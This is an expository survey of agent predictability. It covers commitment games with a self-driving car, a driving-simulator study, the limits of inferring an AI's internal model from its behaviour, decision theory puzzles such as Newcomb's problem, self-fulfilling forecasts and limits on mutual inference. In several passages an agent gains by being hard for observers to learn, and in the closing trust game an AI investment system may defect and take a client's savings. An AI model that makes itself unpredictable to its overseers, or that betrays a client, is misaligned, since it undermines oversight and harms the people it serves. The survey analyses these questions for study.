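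For the car and the pedestrian, these two guarantees allow losses of 9 and 11 points. Neither is useful, because the car can limit its loss to 1 point by always stopping. Both benefit if the pedestrian can predict what the car will do, but the car also benefits from driving on as often as it can without exhausting the pedestrian's patience.

### Simulated meetings

Karabag and colleagues simulated 100 meetings with a pedestrian who follows the softmax rule. When the pedestrian was almost fully rational ($\lambda = 100$), the car's best policy under full information was to stop 53% of the time. Even after 100 meetings, this policy had a lower average payoff than policies that stopped more often. A less rational pedestrian ($\lambda = 5$) responded less to what they had seen, so the gaps between policies were smaller.

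They also generated 10,000 games with random payoffs in which each party had four actions and their interests partly agreed. To choose the leader's strategy, they maximised

$$SR(x) - c\,\nu(x)^2$$

where $c$ is a penalty on randomness. With $c = 100$, the leader played deterministic strategies and the follower predicted it perfectly after one meeting. This gave a better average for about the first 45 meetings. Over longer periods, the leader did better with no penalty, though it still had a gap after 100 meetings. A leader should therefore consider how many times it expects to meet the same follower before deciding how much to randomise.

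In one game, the follower's errors provide some of the randomness the leader needs. Each party picks a number. The leader wins if the sum is between 0.01 and 5, and the follower wins if it is between −5 and −0.01. The leader draws its number from a bell curve. The follower estimates the curve's average from past draws and picks a number that should bring the sum to about −2.5. The leader can win only if the sum varies enough to be above zero sometimes.

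If the follower knows the average of the leader's choices, the leader has at best a 24% chance of winning, which requires a standard deviation of about 4.8. If the follower has seen only one past choice, the error in its estimate adds to the variation, so a standard deviation of 4.8 is too random and lowers the leader's chance of winning. The leader can restore its chance to 24% by reducing the standard deviation to 3.4.

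### Drivers at a junction

Karabag and colleagues studied how people learn by putting 24 participants aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant drove up to a T-junction and tried to turn left while a self-driving car approached on the main road. The payoffs were the same as in the pedestrian game, with the participant in the pedestrian's role.

The six types of car stopped with different probabilities. Each participant met two types, 15 times each. Before every meeting, they estimated how likely the car was to stop and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives their average confidence after the last meeting, along with what the car would earn if drivers knew its policy.

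| Car stops | Car's average if drivers know the policy | Drivers' final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | −7.2 | 4.12 |
| 25% | −6.0 | 3.71 |
| 40% | −4.8 | 4.14 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 3.77 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4.22 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 4.28 |

Most participants started at 50% and adjusted their estimates more slowly than the frequencies they had seen justified. On average, their estimates approached the true probability for most types of car, and did so fastest for the cars that stopped 10% or 90% of the time. However, two participants kept expecting the 10% car to stop more often than not. Confidence didn't follow the same pattern, since people were more confident about the 40% car than about the more predictable 25% car.

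The car that stopped 60% of the time lost points on average and did worse than the cars that stopped 75% and 90% of the time, although it should have earned the most if drivers had known its policy. A car that always stopped would also have beaten it. The 60% car's poor result is roughly what the theory predicts. If drivers had followed the observed frequencies exactly, it would have averaged −0.40 from the second meeting to the last, compared with 0.25 for the 75% car and 0.18 for the 90% car. But each type of car met only about eight people, so the study is better evidence that the 60% policy does badly than of how the other two compare.

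The cars that stopped less than half the time did better than they would have if drivers had known their policies, because a driver who knew would never stop for them. Participants sometimes stopped because they had misjudged the car, and also stopped more often than their own experience justified. An agent can therefore benefit from having a policy that is hard to learn if people who knew it would respond in a way that harms the agent.

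### Two agents that behave alike until something changes

The pedestrian can always learn more by watching longer, because the car's policy and the road stay the same. But watching longer may not help an observer predict what an agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows what such an observer can infer from a perfect record of past behaviour.

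The agent is assumed to act as if it had an internal model of how its environment works, and to choose whatever has the highest average utility according to that model. The model is a *structural causal model*, a set of rules that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model. The agent is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the familiar environment.

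In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to maximise the number of patients who recover. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have high blood pressure.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
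| 5 | Low | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Now suppose it has to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone high blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high. The AI's model could therefore contain any answer for those three types.

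Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the table. In the first, treatment 1 would now cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An AI with the first model keeps using treatment 1, while an AI with the second switches to treatment 0. Until the second drug arrives, the two AIs behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart however many patients they watch.

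### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every internal model that fits the record. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

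Forty percent of the patients already had high blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, which contributes 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. Among the other 60%, either treatment could cure everyone while the other cures no one, so this group could add or subtract up to 0.6. According to the AI's model, the total advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

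If $z$ is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, z) - P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) > 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

$Y = 1$ means success, and all the probabilities come from the familiar environment. The left side is the advantage of $d$ in cases that already met the condition, and the right side is the share of cases that didn't. If 80% of patients already had high blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured half of them while treatment 0 cured none, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI would keep using treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact, meaning that when it fails for every pair of decisions, models that fit the record disagree about which decision is best. They also give a version for agents that know something about each case before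 deciding.

The observer needs to know what has changed. If the agent learns only that *something* about blood pressure will be different, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Knowing how common each condition will be in the new environment helps, but may not be enough. If the medical AI moves to a population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, the test that Bellot and colleagues derive for this case still doesn't let the observer rule out either treatment.

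An observer learns more from seeing the agent in more environments than from watching it longer in one, because each environment in which the agent is grounded rules out further models. An agent that wants to be predictable in unfamiliar conditions should therefore let others see it and the results of its decisions under varied conditions.

The observer still can't learn some things they might want to know about the AI's model. Treatment 1 harms a patient who would have recovered with treatment 0 but doesn't recover with treatment 1. From the overall cure rates, the observer can work out only that the AI's model puts the share of such patients between 0 and 40%. Behaviour reveals even less about whether, according to the model, a patient would have done equally well as a member of another demographic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the record of behaviour is always compatible with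 a difference of zero, and also with large differences.

### The assumptions behind these limits

Most of the assumptions favour the observer. The observer has an unlimited record that includes every possible decision and can see the quantity the agent is maximising. The agent's model of the familiar environment is exactly right, and the agent always picks the best decision according to that model. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the lowest possible advantage of the other treatment over it is above zero.

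| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI's own measure of health is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how the AI's measure relates to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The second row gives estimates from random sampling, which slightly understate the effect. The exact values are −0.60 and −0.90. The last row is the most serious for anyone who trains an AI system on one measure of success and can't be sure the system has adopted it. In that case, past behaviour alone doesn't narrow down what the agent will do after the change.

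If the agent only roughly maximises utility, the observer needs a larger margin before ruling anything out. But knowledge about causes can narrow the range. For example, the observer may know that patients with naturally high blood pressure respond to treatment just as otherwise similar patients would if a drug raised theirs. The observer can then use the recorded cases to learn about cases missing from the record.

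These limits apply to an observer who has only a record of decisions and results. An observer who has the agent's policy may be able to learn more, because the policy also covers what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from its policy.

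## Predictions made before the agent chooses

In a commitment game, the follower responds to a strategy that the leader has already fixed. Decision theorists study a different order of play, in which the observer, whom they call the *predictor*, forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. If the predictor keeps the forecast secret, the agent has to decide whether its choice has any bearing on what the predictor has already done. If the predictor announces the forecast, the agent can do the opposite, so it isn't obvious that any forecast can be right.

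### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of a hidden prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a version with a predictor that has been right in 99% of earlier games. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. If the predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

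| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Decision theorists have three main answers. In each, the agent picks the act $a$ with the highest average payoff over the possible outcomes $o$, but the answers use different probabilities for those outcomes.

| Theory | Probability of an outcome | What the agent lets vary with its act |
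|---|---|---|
| Causal | $P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ | Only what the act causes |
| Evidential | $P(o \mid a)$ | Everything correlated with the act |
| Functional | $P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(F=a))$ | Everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure |

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to $a$ while cutting its links to whatever would normally cause it. $F$ is the output of the agent's decision procedure.

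A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and that nothing the agent does now can change the contents. Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent also accepts that if one act pays more than another in every situation it can't influence, it should choose that act, so it takes both boxes.

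The main objection to causal reasoning is that agents who use it end up poorer. Against Topper's predictor, they average 11,000 dollars, while agents who take one box average 990,000. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes by arguing that the predictor rewards people who choose irrationally. Someone who took both boxes and left with 1,000 dollars would have left with nothing if they had taken only one.

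An evidential agent starts instead from the predictor's record. If the predictor is right with probability $p$ whatever the agent chooses, taking one box is evidence that the box is full, and taking both is evidence that it is empty. The agent should choose the act that it would expect to go best, given that it had chosen it. It takes one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

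This holds when $p$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. People can already predict some simple choices that well. Aaronson cites an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. He also wrote a program that looked for patterns in a person's earlier key presses and regularly predicted the next one with about 70% accuracy.

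Critics object that an evidential agent treats correlation as causation. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In Topper's example, 65% of smokers get cancer, compared with 26% of non-smokers. If cancer costs 100 points and smoking is worth 5, an evidential agent expects −60 points from smoking and −26 from abstaining. It therefore abstains, although abstaining can't change its genes.

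Defenders of the evidential theory reply that the gene must work through something the agent can notice, such as a craving. Once the agent knows whether it has the craving, it learns nothing more about the gene from deciding to smoke. But this reply may also undermine the theory's case for taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. An agent that knew its own inclinations as well as the predictor did would learn nothing about the opaque box from its choice, so it would take both boxes.

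Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory so that an agent could get the million in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking case. The agent assumes that the predictor studied how the agent makes decisions, and that a decision procedure always gives the same output for the same problem. The prediction and the act then both depend on that output, so the agent should choose the output with the best consequences, including those that come through the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking one box. In the smoking case, the agent smokes because the gene doesn't depend on its decision procedure.

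It is hard to say what depends on a decision procedure. According to Topper, the theory's biggest open problem is the lack of a method for finding such dependencies in data. The agent also has to ask what would follow if its procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. For a fixed procedure and a fixed problem, a different output is logically impossible, so it is unclear what would follow from it.

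### Death in Damascus

A causal agent has a clear answer to Newcomb's problem but not to Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the city it predicted. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 points and the journey subtracts 1.

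| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| The man travels to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

This is matching pennies with Death as the observer, except that Death has already moved. If the man leans towards going to Aleppo, he concludes that Death is probably there and that he would do better to stay. Once he leans towards staying, he concludes he would do better to leave.

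Some causal theorists let the man keep deliberating until his beliefs settle. They settle at a 50.05% chance that Death is in Damascus, because staying and leaving then both have an expected value of 499.5 points. But he still has to choose one, and if Death predicts with 99% accuracy, men who stay average 10 points and men who leave average 9, far below the 499.5 he expects.

An evidential agent compares the 10 with the 9 and stays. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), reach the same answer with functional decision theory. If the man's procedure sent him to Aleppo, Death would almost certainly be there, so he may as well save the cost of the journey. Once he has decided to stay, though, he is 99% sure that Death is in Damascus and that a cheap journey would save him. Under functional decision theory, this is no reason to leave, because if he were the kind of man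 who would leave at this point, Death would have gone to Aleppo.

### Whether a coin helps

The man might do better by tossing a coin to choose a city. If Death can't foresee the toss, the man survives half the time and averages 499.5 points. An evidential or functional agent, who could otherwise expect 10 points, would give as much as 489.5 points to use the coin.

Arif Ahmed used a case like this against causal decision theory in *Dicing with Death* (2014). When the causal agent's beliefs have settled, it expects 499.5 points whether it stays, leaves or tosses the coin. It therefore won't give up even one point to use the coin, although the coin would raise its chance of survival from 1% to 50%. Ahmed argues that anyone playing hide-and-seek should prefer an opponent who can't predict where they will hide, and that a theory that denies this must be false. A causal theorist can reply that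 Death is already in one of the two cities. Given the man's beliefs at that moment, each way of choosing gives him about the same chance of avoiding Death.

The coin is useless if Death can foresee how it will land. The man then averages 9.5 points, less than he would get by staying. Trying to pick at random in his head may not work either, as Aaronson's key-press program shows. Death may also foresee that the man will toss a coin, because the decision to randomise can come from a fixed procedure, as Topper points out. But knowing this doesn't help Death unless he can also predict the result or punish the man for tossing.

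Nozick included such a punishment in Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise deliberately. Without this rule, an agent could exploit a predictor that knew its policy but not the result of the draw, and that filled the box whenever one-boxing was more likely. An agent that took one box 51% of the time and both boxes 49% of the time would always get a full box, and would average 1,000,490 dollars. With Nozick's rule, the same policy averages only 490 dollars.

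### Taking money from a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory can blame the predictor for its poor results, because the predictor offered it less money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent gives up money it could have kept.

A seller offers two closed boxes for 1 dollar each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted what the buyer will do and put 3 dollars into each box it expected the buyer not to take. Its predictions are right 75% of the time.

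At least one box must contain 3 dollars, so the probabilities that the two boxes are full add up to at least 1. A causal buyer concludes that at least one box has a probability of one half or more of being full. It expects that box to contain at least 1.50 dollars, so it buys the box for 1 dollar. But whichever box it buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the purchase and left that box empty. The box therefore contains an average of 75 cents and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents, which is why an evidential buyer declines.

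One causal reply is that the buyer made a reasonable bet, given what it believed about boxes whose contents it couldn't change. This defence is harder to accept here than for two-boxing, because the buyer can also work out in advance that it will lose money on average. Another reply is that the buyer should toss a coin to choose a box. As in Damascus, this works only if the seller can't predict the toss or punish the buyer for it. The chosen box then contains at least 1.50 dollars on average.

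Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a *diachronic Dutch book*, a series of offers at different times that leads the agent into a certain loss. The day before the sale, the seller offers to cancel it for a fee, such as 20 cents. The causal agent expects to buy a box the next day and lose an average of 25 cents, so it pays. It could have avoided any loss by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

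Some philosophers doubt that such a loss proves an agent irrational, because the agent makes its two choices at different times and considers different consequences each time. On the first day it can affect whether it will take part in the sale, but on the second it can only choose between boxes that the seller has already filled. Still, the agent is paying to protect itself from its own later choice, which an evidential agent does not need to do.

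### When the agent sees what the predictor did

In some versions of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Box A always contains the smaller prize. The predictor puts the larger prize in box B only if it expects that the agent would take only box B after seeing that both boxes are full.

A causal agent who sees two full boxes takes both. An evidential agent does too, because its choice is no longer evidence about a prize it can already see. A functional agent takes only the larger prize, which is perhaps the hardest of its choices to defend. It does so because, if its procedure took both boxes in this situation, it would probably never have seen two full boxes.

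If the larger prize is $H$ and the smaller one is $L$, being an agent that leaves the smaller prize pays when the predictor's accuracy is above

$$\frac{H}{2H-L}$$

For the original prizes, the threshold is about 0.50025. It is lower than in the ordinary problem because an agent that sees an empty box B can still take box A.

Topper describes a similar problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town in return for 1,000 dollars on arrival. The traveller has no money with him, and nothing will force him to pay later. The driver can predict with 70% accuracy whether he will pay. Being left in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing a million dollars. A traveller who would pay loses 300,700 dollars on average, while one who wouldn't loses 700,000. A causal agent knows in the desert that it won't pay once it reaches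 town, so it would like to bind itself to paying. A functional agent would pay even without a binding commitment.

These problems are consistent even for an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw two full boxes. If the agent would take both, the predictor leaves box B empty, so the agent never gets to disprove the forecast. If the predictor instead had to forecast what the agent would actually do, an agent that took one box whenever B was empty and both whenever B was full would make any forecast wrong.

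### Letting the theories compete

Topper hoped to settle the dispute by seeing which agents would spread through a population. In his simulations, agents that earn more leave more copies of themselves, and a few agents change type at random in each generation.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor with 99% accuracy, a functional agent averages 9,910 and a causal agent 1,100. Functional agents took over quickly, even when every agent was causal at the start. Topper also ran six simulations with random prizes and random accuracies above one half, and functional agents quickly took over in three. They have no advantage when the predictor is too inaccurate for the prizes, because they then take both boxes, as causal agents do.

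Topper also paired agents at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal that identified the other's type with 90% accuracy. Functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent, causal agents always defected, and unconditional cooperators always cooperated. With equal numbers of each type, functional agents averaged 6.8 points, causal agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1.

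The functional agents needed a signal that was at least about 65% accurate to take over. At 60% or below, they always defected and did no better than causal agents. When 90% of the population started as causal agents, functional agents still took over eventually, but only because some agents randomly changed type, which kept adding to their numbers. Without those changes, causal agents stayed at about 90% of the population.

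In the last game, every agent tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Functional agents assumed that others of their type would guess the same number, while causal agents ignored others of their type when estimating the average. The population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal. Topper admits that his causal agents modelled each other only crudely.

These results support functional decision theory less than they may seem to. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could do just as well by cooperating with anyone who seemed to be of its own type, without reasoning about decision procedures. When everyone in the population was functional, Topper's functional agents still defected after a wrong signal, which he considers a flaw in the model. The Newcomb simulation also doesn't rebut causal theorists, who already accept that one-boxers get richer but deny that this makes their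 choice rational.

### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

The predictors so far have sometimes been wrong. In 2000, Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed studying games in which every player predicts every other player perfectly. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) explains how this differs from Nash's approach. Suppose the other players correctly expect Mary to choose S. Nash's approach assumes that if she switched to T, they would still have expected S, whereas perfect prediction assumes they would have expected T. The problem is then to find an outcome that the players will still bring about when they all foresee it.

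Suppose Parfit's driver can predict the traveller perfectly. If the traveller were going to refuse to pay, the driver would foresee it and leave him in the desert, so any ride must end with payment. The driver prefers a paid ride to driving on alone, so he picks the traveller up, and the traveller pays.

When players move at the same time, one can find the outcome by elimination. One first works out the highest payoff each player can guarantee itself by choosing a particular action, then rules out every outcome that gives some player less than that player's guaranteed payoff, and repeats the process with the outcomes that remain.

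In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself at least 4 points by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which one player gets 1. The remaining outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 7 points, and mutual defection, which gives each 4. Each player can therefore now guarantee itself 7 by cooperating, which rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

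The method doesn't always leave an outcome. Suppose the two friends in the meeting game prefer different cafés.

| | Second friend goes to A | Second friend goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First friend goes to B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each friend can guarantee 1 point by going to their own favourite café, which rules out the outcome where both get nothing. Each can then guarantee 2 points by going to the other's favourite, which rules out the outcome where both get 1. Only the two successful meetings remain. Each friend can now guarantee 3 points by going to their own favourite, but each meeting gives one friend only 2. This rules out both meetings, so no outcome of the game is compatible with perfect prediction.

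Fourny reports that when players take turns, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes, exactly one outcome survives. It is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. With simultaneous moves, at most one outcome survives, and it is Pareto-optimal if it exists. Fourny's 2019 paper extends the idea to games in which players see only some of the earlier moves. It considers only pure strategies, so it doesn't cover players who choose by tossing a coin.

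### Telling the agent the forecast

Fourny's players all know the outcome in advance and choose to bring it about. By contrast, an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong will do the opposite of any definite forecast it hears. If told it will press the left button, it presses the right one, and vice versa. The predictor may know exactly how the agent responds to each forecast and still be unable to announce a correct one.

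The predictor can avoid this by keeping the forecast secret until the agent has acted. Aaronson suggests putting it in a sealed envelope. The predictor could also send the forecast encrypted and reveal the key later. Either way, the agent can check afterward whether the forecast was right, but can't read it beforehand and deliberately do something else.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that even secrecy might not be enough. His argument has these steps.

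1. The agent wants to do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.
2. The agent can have the same information, the same knowledge of natural laws and the same ability to calculate as the predictor.
3. The agent can therefore work out the forecast for itself.
4. It then does the opposite, so the forecast is wrong.

If this is right, some human choices are unpredictable even if natural laws determine everything people do.

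David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the agent have time to finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's reasoning to the end, the predictor to predict the agent's choice and the agent to work out the forecast. However long the agent calculates, some predictor could have enough time to predict the choice, and some agent could have enough time to reproduce that predictor's forecast. But the same two parties can't both have enough time to finish after the other, so Scriven's argument is valid only if it assumes something impossible.

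The predictor may need only a little more computing time than the agent. Aaronson points out that if an agent's program takes $n^2$ steps, a predictor can simulate it in about $n^{2.0001}$. The party that can calculate for longer therefore wins in Scriven's regress, unlike the regress of suspicion between an agent and its observer, which has no natural stopping point.

Later philosophers have returned to the case in which the agent does learn the forecast. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) distinguish a predictor outside the universe from one that is part of it. In a deterministic universe, an outside predictor could in principle foresee everything. A predictor inside the universe may affect what it is trying to predict, so determinism doesn't guarantee that it can foresee everything. Jenann Ismael (2019) considers a device that acts against any prediction it receives. The device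 needs no intelligence and could be a lamp that switches on when it receives the signal "off" and stays off when it receives the signal "on". Natural laws can determine what the lamp will do after each signal even though neither signal is a correct forecast.

### Forecasts that stay true when people hear them

The contrary agent can defeat any definite forecast, but the predictor could announce a probability instead. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public economic forecast can be correct even if people react to it, and Herbert Simon separately showed the same for election polls that change how people vote.

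Let $q$ be the announced probability that an agent will act, and let $f(q)$ be the actual probability after it hears the announcement. The forecast is correct if $f(q) = q$. Suppose the agent is somewhat contrary, with

$$f(q) = 0.8 - 0.6q$$

| Announced probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

The only correct forecast is 50%. More generally, at least one correct forecast exists whenever $f$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. At $q=0$, the actual probability can't be below the announced one, and at $q=1$ it can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some $q$ from 0 to 1. For several linked forecasts, such as the vote shares of several parties, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to more than one number.

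A predictor that correctly forecasts a 50% chance of acting will still be right only half the time when it guesses what a single agent will do. If it instead announced that the agent would certainly act, or certainly wouldn't, it would be right only 20% of the time. The forecast is more informative about a large group. If 1,000 people respond independently in this way to the announcement that half of them will act, the number who do will typically be within about 16 of 500.

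The predictor also has to know how people will respond, or find out by trial and error. If it first announced 80% and then announced the previous result each time, its forecasts would be 80%, 32%, 61%, 44% and so on, getting closer to 50%. They converge because a change of one percentage point in the forecast changes the response by only 0.6 points. If the response changed by more than one point, the forecasts would swing further and further from the correct one, even though a correct forecast would still exist.

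Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose an agent always acts if the announced probability is below 50% and never acts otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, including 50%. The agent could make a 50% forecast correct by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to act, but an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong has no reason to do this.

When people tend to do what they hear others will do, several forecasts may be correct. For example, savers may withdraw their money from a bank because they expect others to. If the share who withdraw is

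$$f(q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

then forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all correct. Starting at 60%, a forecaster who kept announcing the latest result would next announce 65% and then 72%, and eventually nearly everyone would withdraw. Starting at 40%, the forecasts would fall towards zero. The forecaster therefore helps to decide what happens, and being accurate doesn't tell it which forecast to choose.

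### Two devices that predict each other

Lewis and Richardson's reply depends on how long each party can calculate. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a limit on mutual prediction that doesn't depend on time or computing power. He also rejects an earlier claim that a forecast of someone's future can't allow for the effect of their learning it. His reason is that engineers already have methods for handling such effects.

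Wolpert starts with the set $U$ of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions on this set. The *setup* $X$ describes how someone prepared the device, including the question they asked it. The *conclusion* $Y$ is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

A device *weakly infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, the device can be set up to answer correctly whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history that includes that setup. Wolpert uses the same definition for prediction, observation and memory because it doesn't depend on when the device answers.

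It follows that no device can weakly infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" Answering yes would be wrong because its answer isn't no, and answering no would be wrong because its answer is no. Every device therefore has something it can't infer, even in a deterministic universe. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that an intellect with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future.

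A second device might be able to predict the first. But Wolpert also proves that two devices can't weakly infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other.

To prove this, suppose Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. Bob would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer would always match hers. Alice would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer no?", so her answer would always be the opposite of his. Since Alice and Bob are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history. In that history, their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

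Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid in which each cell holds one purple and one yellow particle, and each particle can point up or down. The purple device's setup picks a row, and the yellow device's setup picks a column. Each device's conclusion is the direction of its own particle in the cell where the row and column meet. To infer the yellow particle, the purple device needs one row where the two particles always point the same way and another where they always point opposite ways. Every column crosses both rows, so no column can have particles that always match or always differ. The yellow device therefore can't reliably answer "Is the purple particle up?" or "Is the purple particle down?"

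The theorem still allows one device to infer the other. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices can even infer each other if their setups are linked. Suppose Alice and Bob always get the same question. If the question is whether the other's answer is yes, they are both right if they both answer yes. If the question is whether the other's answer is no, they are both right if one answers yes and the other no.

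Wolpert's definition counts a guaranteed correct answer even if the device gets it by accident, which makes the impossibility result stronger. But the definition also requires a correct answer in every allowed history, and real predictors rarely need to be that reliable.

A stricter kind of inference resembles running a simulation. One device *strongly infers* another if, for every setup of the second device and either question about its resulting conclusion, the first device has a setup that brings about the second's setup and guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

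The theorem about weak inference becomes much less restrictive when mistakes are possible. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a device 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. He takes the device's best average score on each of the two questions about the other device's conclusion, then averages the two scores. A device that always answers correctly scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

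Wolpert finds two distinguishable devices that can both score arbitrarily close to 1. The proof reaches a contradiction only when one device has to match the second and the second has to differ from the first. Distinguishable devices must have some chance of being in this position, but it can be tiny.

The limit applies again if each device has two equally likely setups and the devices' setups are independent. Wolpert proves that the product of the devices' scores is then at most one quarter. For example, both devices can score one half if each always answers one question correctly and guesses at the other, which makes it right 75% of the time. Under the same conditions, the scores can't add up to more than 1, so if one device predicts the other perfectly, the other can do no better than chance.

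## What transparency does for the agent and for others

Whether an agent gains from being more transparent depends on the game and on whether the agent reveals its goal, its policy or its next action. Parfit's traveller got a ride because the driver could tell that he would pay, while the man in Damascus would have had a better chance of surviving if Death had been unable to predict him.

In their 2023 paper on simulation, Kovařík and colleagues use a trust game in which being readable usually helps. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let an AI system from the company Bobble invest it. If the system cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000, savings and profit.

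| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it earns more by defecting, so she walks out and both get nothing. Being readable usually hurts the agent in the earlier version of matching pennies, where it gets 2 points for an unpredicted Left and 1 for an unpredicted Right.

Revealing its goal can help or harm a company in the trust game. Suppose half of all such companies are honest and would never steal. Alice would lose money on average by trusting one at random, so she trusts none of them, and an honest company gains 25 by proving that it is honest. If 90% were honest, she would trust them all, and a dishonest company would lose 150 if she found out its goal.

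In matching pennies, suppose the observer doesn't know which move is worth 2 points to the agent and thinks both are equally likely. The agent can always play its more valuable move, and the observer will be wrong half the time, so the agent averages 1 point. If the observer knows which move is worth more, the agent can guarantee itself an average of only 2/3 of a point.

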